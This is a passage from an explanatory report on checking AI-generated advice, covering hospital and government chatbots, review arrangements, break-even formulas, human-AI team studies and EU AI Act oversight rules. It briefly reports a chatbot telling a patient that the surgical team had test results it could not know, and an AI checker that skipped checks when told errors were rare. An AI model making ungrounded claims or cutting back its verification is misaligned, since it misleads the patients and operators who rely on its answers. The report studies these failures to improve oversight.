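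If the expert chooses "yes", the patient receives a message that the answer is verified, and if the expert chooses "no", a message to wait for a correction. The expert types the correction as a short note, and the model combines it with the original answer. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 of these combined answers, and the model had included the correction properly in all of them. If the expert hasn't responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second expert, and both get a reminder after six.

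Experts approved 76% of the 1,797 answers they received and marked 18% as inaccurate or incomplete. Nearly half of the answers they marked down were "I don't know" replies. Excluding these, experts found fault with about 174 answers, or roughly 10%. Sachdeva and colleagues looked for hallucinations themselves and found only five. In one, a patient wrote just "Reports?" and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test results, although it had no access to that information.

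Experts added new information in 76% of their corrections and corrected factual errors much less often. Sometimes the expert asked the patient a question instead, because the original message was unclear or the answer depended on the patient's records. This often failed because the bot could not follow a conversation over several messages, so a patient who supplied the requested details could get another "I don't know".

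The experts took an average of 160 minutes to check an answer. Once they had marked one as wrong, they usually sent the correction within two minutes, so almost all of the delay came from waiting for an expert to look. Someone who asks whether they may drink coffee before surgery could easily have drunk it by then. The "unverified" label may do little to prevent this because it is only a general warning. A later message tells the patient whether the particular answer was right, but it helps only if they have not yet acted.

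Checking AI answers after they are sent suits questions that can wait. Patients asked most of their medical questions within three days of surgery, and many concerned recovery, such as when they could exercise or wash their hair. A correction three hours later would often still be in time for those questions. A patient with sudden pain after the operation would need another way to reach a doctor.

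The experts also did not check everything. They ignored only 1.3% of medical questions but 25% of the practical ones, most of them sent on the day before surgery, when patients wanted to know what time to come. The bot couldn't answer because it had no access to the hospital's schedule, so patients asked again. Experts marked about one in eight of the ignored answers "no" but never corrected them, which left those patients in doubt.

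### No reviewer

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services, and has been available in the GOV.UK app since 14 May 2026. Nobody at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, reads an answer before the user does. Public bodies in Britain publish standard records of the algorithms they use. The record for this service, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), states under human review that users see which GOV.UK pages an answer is based on and that the service encourages them to check those pages.

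The volume of questions shows why GDS would do without reviewers. According to the government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. If that meant 50,000 questions a day and each took two minutes to review, the work would need more than 200 full-time reviewers.

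GDS instead had subject specialists and content designers grade answers from two public pilots before the launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and GDS reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the service's scope. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest.

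An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. This is better than inventing a rule, but a claimant who learns about two of three conditions for a benefit may still apply for the wrong one. The service answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

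Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six things that its team measures:

- whether the answer sticks to the GOV.UK pages the system found
- whether it addresses the question, or correctly declines to
- whether the facts are right
- whether it includes all the necessary details
- whether the service performs consistently
- whether the content could embarrass the government

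Accuracy and completeness have separate entries, which is sensible because many AI mistakes are omissions. The model runs a second time to screen each answer before the user sees it, and specialists have tried to provoke harmful replies. Since the pilots, automatic monitoring has flagged possible problems in live answers for a person to review, but this review usually comes too late to help the user who asked.

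Users who follow the links can catch some mistakes themselves. They are better placed than the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web, because GOV.UK Chat gives them the official page. But people who use the service to avoid reading the guidance have little reason to open it. The press release promises "clear, reliable answers instantly" without a search through thousands of pages, while the service's introductory messages ask users to double-check. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the service useful, but GDS analysed only 45 survey responses in that pilot, and people who have not yet acted on a wrong answer can still find it useful.

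A service without reviewers can still offer a way to reach a person. Some users in the GOV.UK Chat pilot wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their records, which the service could not provide. GDS is working on a way to transfer users to the right department's staff within the same conversation, and government helplines remain open. The transfer would help users who ask for a person, but users who do not know that an answer is wrong have no reason to ask.

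An organisation can review a sample of an AI tool's output rather than all of it. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, uses an AI tool to summarise cases for its staff. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The error rate in the Home Office's samples was higher than in its pilot.

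Whether a 0.3% sample is enough depends on its purpose. A faulty summary has only a 3 in 1,000 chance of being checked, so the sample protects almost no one directly. It can still measure the error rate if it is random and large enough. For example, 0.3% of 10,000 summaries is 30. If three of the 30 contained errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. A sample of 300 with 30 errors would narrow that to between about 7% and 14%. Someone also has to act on the result, as GDS did when it used its graded answers to improve the system.

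### Judging separately

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. For the $200 gift in Los Angeles, a caseworker would record "it counts" or "it does not count" before seeing the chatbot's answer, and a supervisor would decide only if the two answers differed.

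The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person doesn't have to vote when the first two agree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. They give a formula for the accuracy of each:

tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

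usual advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × a × c

Here h is the accuracy of a person working alone and a is the accuracy of the AI. When the AI's advice contradicts the person's own judgement, they accept a share c of the correct advice and a share w of the wrong advice. The formulas assume a choice between two answers, two equally skilled people, and independent errors.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. Berger and colleagues found that when advice contradicted people's own answers, they accepted it in 34% of cases if it was correct and in 20% if it was wrong. Based on these numbers, the table shows where each arrangement's right answers come from.

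| First person and AI | Share of all cases | Right with usual advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10.5% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Person wrong, AI right | 25.5% | 8.7% | 17.9% |
| Both wrong | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 76.6% | 84.7% |

Almost all of the tree's gain is in the third row. A person who has made a mistake usually sticks to it when the AI disagrees, but a second person has no mistake to defend and is right 70% of the time. The tree does slightly worse when the AI is wrong, because people who have the right answer are quite good at keeping it.

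Part of the problem with usual advice is that people are reluctant to change their minds. Under the statistical model that Berger and colleagues use, if people became more willing to accept advice but no better at telling good from bad, they might accept 58% of correct opposing advice and 42% of wrong advice. Their accuracy would rise from 77% to 81%, about halfway to the tree's accuracy. To close the rest of the gap, people would have to become better judges of advice or defer to the AI even more.

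The AI alone is right 85% of the time in this example, so the tree does no better than dispensing with people altogether. From the formula, the tree beats the AI only if

(h ÷ (1 − h))² > a ÷ (1 − a)

For the tree to add accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time, people need to be right more than 75% of the time. That threshold rises to 81% when the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 91% when it is right 99% of the time. As models improve, an organisation would therefore need increasingly accurate people, though it might still want people involved for reasons other than accuracy.

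The tree is considerably more accurate when the second person is more expert. If this tie-breaker is right 90% of the time, and the first person and the AI are unchanged, the tree is right 92% of the time, more often than the AI or the expert alone. The expert would be needed in only 36% of cases, whereas a senior adviser using Caddy has to look at every question.

### What ten datasets showed

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, spotting manipulated videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For every case, the researchers paired people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared those decisions with those of people who had received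 the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 3.7 and 5.3. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, from 22% for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews. Each disagreement needs a second person, so 100 cases would take 122 to 149 human judgements instead of 100.

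The gain depends on the AI being right more often than not. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time, and when they were wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. Tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47% when it was wrong. They would have done better than 47% if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, so people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. If tie-breakers in the worked example performed as they did in the data, the tree's accuracy would fall from 85% to about 83%.

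Some of the studies also compared the tree with AI advice that included explanations. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two, and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. A tie-breaker on that task was little better than guessing, and people would have done better to follow the AI, which was right 87% of the time. The tree was also worse than ordinary AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants.

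Nobody in these studies made their judgements as part of a tree. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might think harder or try to guess which answer was the AI's. To keep the judgement independent, an organisation would have to withhold both answers until the tie-breaker had decided. Some of the AIs were also old. The headline dataset used ChatGPT 3.5, which was right only 52% of the time under the study's scoring.

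The bigger obstacle to using the tree for advice is that advice rarely has only two possible answers. A doctor and CataractBot could give different but compatible instructions about exercise after surgery, and someone would have to decide whether the instructions agree. The tree fits best where advice depends on a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether income counts, whether a symptom needs a doctor today or whether a deadline has passed. Staff could use the tree for that judgement and then let the AI draft the explanation.

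### Asking for a judgement first

A popular safeguard is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In the tree's results, people who did this resisted wrong advice well but also ignored two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. The safeguard works better if a second person settles the disagreement with the AI than if the first person has to admit a mistake.

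It also requires someone who knows enough to make a useful first judgement. Trainees ask Caddy questions because they do not know the answer, so asking them to guess first would slow them down and add little information. Their supervisors do have relevant knowledge, but they may anchor on a draft if they read it before forming their own view, as the Greek teachers probably did with the suggested mark. If supervisors had to answer every question before reading the draft, however, most of the time saving would disappear.

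A service could compromise by asking supervisors to answer a random sample of questions, perhaps one in 20, before seeing the AI's drafts. This would barely slow the work, and it would give a better estimate of how often the drafts are wrong than the approval rate does. It would also show whether supervisors approve drafts that contradict their own answers.

### Showing the reviewer the evidence

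Kryss Macleod of Manchester Metropolitan University and Bruce Austin, who is also at Citizens Advice, have studied how Caddy's people, documents and software work together. Their paper, *Seeing the System*, argues that review is meaningful only if reviewers can see the sources and their dates, understand the system's limits, and have the power to reject an answer or pass it to someone else. The organisation must also keep a record of what the reviewer saw and did. Without these conditions, the reviewer is responsible for an answer but has little control over it.

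This is an argument rather than an experiment, but the court study in Los Angeles supports the part about sources. Law students in that study caught most of an AI's mistakes when it quoted the relevant passage and linked to the page. A link alone is less helpful because GOV.UK Chat's users may have to read a long page to find the sentence that matters, and a supervisor with four minutes could have the same problem. The source's date matters too, because advice that accurately quotes last year's benefit rates is still wrong.

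A reviewer cannot tell from sources alone whether a rule fits the client. i.AI evaluated an AI system that looked for problems in patients' prescriptions, using 277 cases reviewed by experts. The system detected every known problem, but found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient, not medical knowledge. A reviewer therefore needs the client's details as well as the source, and a way to ask for any that are missing. CataractBot's doctors could ask for missing details, but the bot could not handle the reply.

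### Reusing corrections

A correction is more useful if it also improves later answers. At the Bangalore hospital, a senior surgeon reviewed 290 of the answers that other experts had checked and added 205 to the bot's collection, editing about half of them first. The surgeon removed names and dates specific to one patient and often added detail. Experts rated 65.6% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four.

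Part of this rise could be due to the experts becoming less careful or the questions becoming easier. But the share of "I don't know" replies, which does not depend on how strictly the experts checked, fell by about 8 percentage points over the study, so the new information probably did help.

The prospect of less work later also seems to have affected which questions the experts answered. Sachdeva and colleagues think experts neglected patients' individual questions partly because the replies could not go into the collection. Patients still need answers to these questions, such as when their own operation will take place, so a hospital that relies on this incentive has to cover them in another way. The researchers suggest connecting the bot to the hospital's records, which would raise privacy concerns.

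Reuse can also spread disagreements between experts. One doctor approved the answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another corrected it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the collection, so the bot's answers varied between "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting them to their own preference. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a separate section for each doctor's advice. Each doctor's patients would then get consistent answers, though patients of different doctors could still get different answers about the same operation.

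GOV.UK Chat covers too much material for this approach. GDS avoids fixes for individual questions because every change has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. Instead, its staff look for patterns in the failures and change how the system searches or writes. For example, some users of the web pilot got no answer because of how they had worded their questions, so GDS had the chatbot ask what they meant. Such fixes take longer but can help people whose questions no reviewer has seen.

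Caddy's developers want to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and perhaps offer it to the public later. Repeated approval by supervisors would be the natural test for including an answer, but it is more reliable when their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each supervisor had a two-thirds chance of missing a certain error, ten in a row would miss it less than 2% of the time. If they all misunderstand the same rule, ten approvals are no better than one. Vetted answers also go out of date, so each would need an owner and a date for its next check. Citizens Advice already uses records of advisers' questions to see which subjects advisers know least about, and the same records could show which stored answers clients had relied on before a rule changed.

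## When does a human check make advice worse, and could another AI do it?

A reviewer can correct an AI's wrong answers but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If the AI is seldom wrong, the reviewer has more chances to introduce errors than to fix them, so a human check can leave people with worse advice than no check. The same is true of a check by another AI.

### The break-even point

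Let e be the share of AI answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the share of wrong answers is

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so ec must be larger than (1 − e)h. This gives the break-even point:

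e > h ÷ (c + h)

For example, a reviewer might correct half of the wrong answers (c = 0.5) and spoil 3% of the right ones (h = 0.03). The break-even point is then an AI error rate of 0.03 ÷ 0.53, or about 5.7%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the review cuts the error rate to 7.7%. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, the same review raises it to 4.4%.

Real reviewers can have much higher break-even points. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an answer with citations from an AI system called CORA. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where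 CORA was wrong (c = 0.34) and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (h = 0.10). Their break-even point was about 24%, almost twice CORA's error rate.

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used to test the hybrid confirmation tree give a similar result. On average, c was about 0.45 and h about 0.18, so the break-even point was about 29%, above the AIs' error rate of 23%. In many of these studies people had already formed their own answer, which probably made them more stubborn. Someone who only approves drafts might spoil fewer right answers, but might also correct fewer wrong ones.

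The formula counts all errors equally. If an uncorrected AI error does harm M and a spoiled right answer does harm S, review reduces total harm only if

e > hS ÷ (cM + hS)

With c and h as in the first illustration, the break-even point falls to 0.6% if the AI's errors are missed emergencies and the reviewer's are unnecessary trips to hospital that do a tenth as much harm. It rises to 37.5% if the reviewer's errors do ten times as much harm as the AI's, for instance by deleting good advice to call an ambulance.

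### People, AI and the two together

The main summary of the evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

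People and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. One research team tested both situations with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

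The comparison is demanding because the stronger partner is identified only after the results are in, and an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are weak evidence about other arrangements. Most tasks also involved choosing from fixed options. In the few that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either partner, though not significantly. Advice usually includes both kinds of work. For example, an adviser might decide whether a gift counts as income and then write an explanation of the rule for the claimant.

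The update suggests that the overall loss has not faded, although Recchia and colleagues point out that it disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

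Recent medical studies show both patterns.

| Task | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about skin conditions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Lung pathology, three tasks | 77.0% to 88.0% | 87.0% to 95.5% | 93.8% to 100% |
| Detecting epilepsy, junior neurologists | 79.3% | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Detecting epilepsy, senior neurologists | 81.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

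The pathology results come from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists using AI did worse than the AI alone on all three tasks. In *EpiScreen* (2026), the source of the epilepsy results, the neurologists and the AI were about equally accurate alone and clearly more accurate together. This can happen only if they make different mistakes and the neurologists can often tell which answer is right. The AI also highlighted the sentences in the patient's records that had influenced its prediction, which may have helped.

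Doctors can benefit from AI without being able to tell good advice from bad. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 throat specialists became more accurate after seeing an AI's assessment of patients' voices, but remained less accurate than the AI alone. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 23.5% of the time. The study attributes their gain to the AI being right more often than not.

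### What changes as models improve

If models overtake professionals, the less favourable pattern will become more common. Models already outscore professionals on some tests. One is HealthBench Professional, which *MDIA* (2026) describes as 525 tasks taken from doctors' conversations with chatbots and graded against checklists written by doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. However, OpenAI built both the test and the product, and the same model scored 48.1 outside the product. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, but on complex cases that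 a general physician would often pass to a specialist.

Professionals still do better in some settings, particularly when they have to draw out the information themselves. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with psychiatric clinicians in simulated consultations. On objective measures of competence, medical trainees scored 27 percentage points higher than the best specialised medical model, and experts scored 37 points higher. The experts were also better at interviewing, though the best models matched or beat them at choosing treatments.

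Some apparent successes of human checking may not last. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that accuracy was highest when people had not questioned the model. They suggest that people often answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. People who do this are not checking the model's answers. They raise accuracy by adding facts the model lacks, and they will have fewer of these to add as models improve.

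A better model also affects how much checking is worth the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking a draft costs more time than it saves:

minutes needed to find an error ÷ (minutes lost if it gets through − minutes needed to fix it)

If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 to deal with the consequences of missing it, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. This is much lower than the 5.7% in the first illustration, because Lijo assumes that the checker never makes a right answer wrong.

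To stop checking safely, an organisation needs evidence that the error rate is below its threshold. For 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. For a threshold of 5.7%, 52 drafts without an error would be enough. The evidence applies only to the kind of question that was checked, and a new model or a change in the rules would be a reason to start the checks again.

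### Delay, price and people who get no advice

Accuracy is not the only thing a check affects. A correct answer that arrives too late may be useless, as with some of the questions to CataractBot just before surgery. Reviewers also limit how many people a service can help. Suppose a charity can either send out 1,000 unchecked AI answers a day or have staff review 300. With the illustrative reviewer and an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the charity would give

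- without review, 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones
- with review, 277 right answers, 23 wrong ones and no answer to 700 people

If getting no answer does neither good nor harm, the unchecked service does more good unless a wrong answer does more than about eight times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer about opening hours probably isn't that harmful, but one about chest pain might be. The 700 people may instead ask a general chatbot, in which case the charity's review protects none of them. News Decoder's *Does AI know more than your doctor?* describes many people turning to AI for medical advice as waits for doctors get longer.

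Reviewing AI advice also costs money, but leaving it unreviewed can raise costs. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals AI recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile, but if most were not, a doctor who removed the unnecessary ones could save more than the review cost.

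### Loss of skill

People who rarely work without AI may become worse at noticing its errors. Berger and colleagues call this a paradox, because the person keeps the final say but may lose the ability to use it well. They cite Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of doctors in Poland who used AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

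Loss of skill would make review less useful even if the AI stayed the same. If the reviewer in the example went from correcting 50% of errors to 30%, the break-even point would rise from 5.7% to 9.1%.

Studies of education suggest a possible remedy. Berger and colleagues cite early evidence that students learn less when they use AI as a crutch, but also studies with better results when people use it intermittently or try to solve a problem themselves first. An organisation could have reviewers handle some cases without AI, which would give them practice and show how accurate they are alone.

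### Checking only some answers

An organisation can reduce these costs by having a person check only some answers. It can choose them by how risky the case is, by how uncertain the model is, or at random.

The simplest way to refer cases by risk is to select them by topic. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes a psychiatric chatbot that leaves most questions about drug interactions to clinicians, because the answers depend heavily on the patient. A statistical model can also estimate which cases are most likely to contain errors. Many American states use such models to decide which food-assistance cases to check before paying benefits.

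Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated having a language model also read each case file and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a payslip. Under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. In the data, 27 jurisdictions were at or above that level. Checking the cases with the highest risk scores brought 25 of them below it, compared with 19 for checking the AI's flags and 26 for combining the two. Using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

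Much of that saving follows from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when these numbers changed, but no one has yet tested it with a real language model. The AI also cannot flag information the file does not contain, so it would find no discrepancy if the woman in Los Angeles never mentioned her brother's $200.

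Referral by uncertainty sends a person the answers the model is least confident in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 least confident answers. The illustrative reviewer would correct 30 of those 60 errors and spoil about 4 right answers, leaving 74 errors overall. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would take five times as much work and leave 77 errors. The total is higher because only 5% of the other 800 answers are wrong, which is below the break-even point.

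The other 40 errors would reach users however good the reviewer was. A model can be confident and wrong because it learned a common misconception, or because it found New Zealand's rule on gifts and summarised it perfectly. It may also have received an incomplete question, like the one about the headache that did not mention a sudden start. In each case the answer fits the information the model has, so nothing makes it uncertain. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out how to set a confidence threshold, but it makes two assumptions that are not safe for advice: that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes.

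A single threshold for all questions would also be wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule under which review is worthwhile only if

chance that the answer is wrong > reviewer's remaining error rate + cost of review ÷ loss from an error

If reviewed answers are still wrong 3% of the time and a review costs £5, an answer that could lose someone £500 is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 4%. For an answer that could lose them £50, the threshold is 13%.

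Random checks are the best way to find confident errors, because they do not depend on the model's confidence or on anyone's idea of where the risk lies. In the food-assistance programme, state auditors already interview a random sample of households again each month and collect new information. Officials know from these audits that people leave income unreported, and Chohlas-Wood used them to estimate what the AI's flags would miss. Random checks can also show which kinds of answer should go to a reviewer.

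### Could another AI do the checking?

An AI checker can read every answer in seconds and does not tire over a long queue. In a common design, a second model compares each claim in an answer with the cited source and flags any that the source does not support.

CORA's results give an idea of how many errors such a check could catch. Three doctors each judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers to 192 questions. By majority vote, 38 answers had no supporting citation, and 13 of those were wrong. The other 154 had support, and 11 of them were wrong. A checker that agreed with the doctors would have flagged 13 of the 24 wrong answers, along with 25 right ones, and missed the other 11 errors because the citations seemed to support them.

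Those 11 would also be hard for a person to catch. When doctors were right at first and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 where they did not. Linking to sources can therefore make some errors more convincing.

Sending the flagged answers to a doctor would not necessarily help either. In 75 of the cases where doctors saw no supporting citation, either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of them. The doctors' final answers were right in only 40, because the doctors rejected most of CORA's correct answers along with the wrong ones. A missing citation shows that an answer needs more evidence, so it may be better to have someone look up the rule than to ask for a quick second judgement.

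AI checkers can also rely too much on a draft. Lijo had a model check short business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings, and told it what checking and missed errors would cost. When the model was also given the drafts' true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was given one-tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment was small and tested only one model, but it suggests that an operator should require an AI checker to test every claim rather than let it decide how much to check.

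An AI that looks for problems will sometimes object to things that are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated comments on papers in *Nature* and related journals. The best human reviewer's comments on each paper were correct 92.3% of the time, and three AI reviewers' comments were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate. But the AI reviewers raised more of the important problems. If a service automatically rewrote its advice after every objection, mistaken objections would spoil right answers, just as an overcautious person would.

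The biggest difficulty with using a second AI as the checker is that it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and a checker catches 80% of the errors it would not make itself and spoils 3% of right answers. If the two models share no errors, the final error rate is 4.7%. If the checker would also make half of the adviser's errors, and misses all of those, the rate is 8.7%. Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap but will not remove it, because both have probably learned from much of the same text. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from a different family to audit the AI agents in their 2026 update, and they warn that the two may still make similar errors. Measuring how many errors the models share requires a check against the facts, such as a random audit by people who look up the rules.

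### What people can add

The best reason to keep a person involved is that they can find out things nobody has written down. A caseworker can ask the woman in Los Angeles whether anyone has given her money, and a nurse can notice that a patient is confused. A chatbot can ask questions too, but it depends on what the user types, and it cannot call the brother or examine the patient.

People can supply this information without making the final decision. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists who made the final decision with AI support were 74.3% accurate. The AI was 82.4% accurate alone and 84.1% accurate when it received the radiologists' assessments. The difference between the AI's two results is small compared with the uncertainty, but both are well above the radiologists' accuracy.

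Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. This may justify human review even when it doesn't make the advice more accurate, because someone harmed by the advice needs a person who can explain it and put things right. But a reviewer who has four minutes per case and cannot tell which answers are wrong would only take the blame.

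Finally, some questions have no answer that a checker could mark right or wrong. A patient may have to choose between a treatment that could prolong life by a few months and more comfortable weeks at home. A daughter may ask whether to lend money to a father who has never repaid her. The break-even formula doesn't apply, because the best choice depends on what the person values. An adviser who knows them can ask what matters most and remind them of what they have said before. People don't always come across as kinder, however. In *MentalHospital*, the best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, while the human experts scored 1.22.

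## What does the law require of the human check, and who answers when it fails?

Most laws that require a person to check an AI's output apply to organisations that make decisions about people, or to licensed professionals such as doctors and stockbrokers. They usually do not apply to a general chatbot's answer to a consumer. Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell people, but the best-known rulings do not settle what a chatbot's maker owes someone who followed the chatbot's advice on health or money.

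### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The others are for use in eight sensitive areas listed in *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. These areas include employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services and benefits.

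The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. A high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

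Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Article 14 does not mention underreliance, which Gosciak and colleagues considered the larger problem among caseworkers. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since general warnings did little in some of the experiments. Article 14 requires effective oversight but gives no way to measure it, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. When a system identifies someone by their face or other physical features, Article 14 usually requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for advice.

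No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need for showing compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the delay became law in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

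A separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. It covers ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't help users work out which answers are wrong.

### Which advice counts as high-risk?

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples for public benefits. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk because its answers influence the decision, even though the official remains responsible for it. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the official must review them. A tool that matches people with suitable public services but doesn't assess whether they qualify falls outside the category.

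If the woman in Los Angeles lived in the EU, Article 14 would apply to a chatbot that the benefits office used to help decide whether her brother's $200 counted as income. It probably would not apply if a charity's caseworker used the same chatbot to explain the rule to her, although a wrong answer could cost her just as much.

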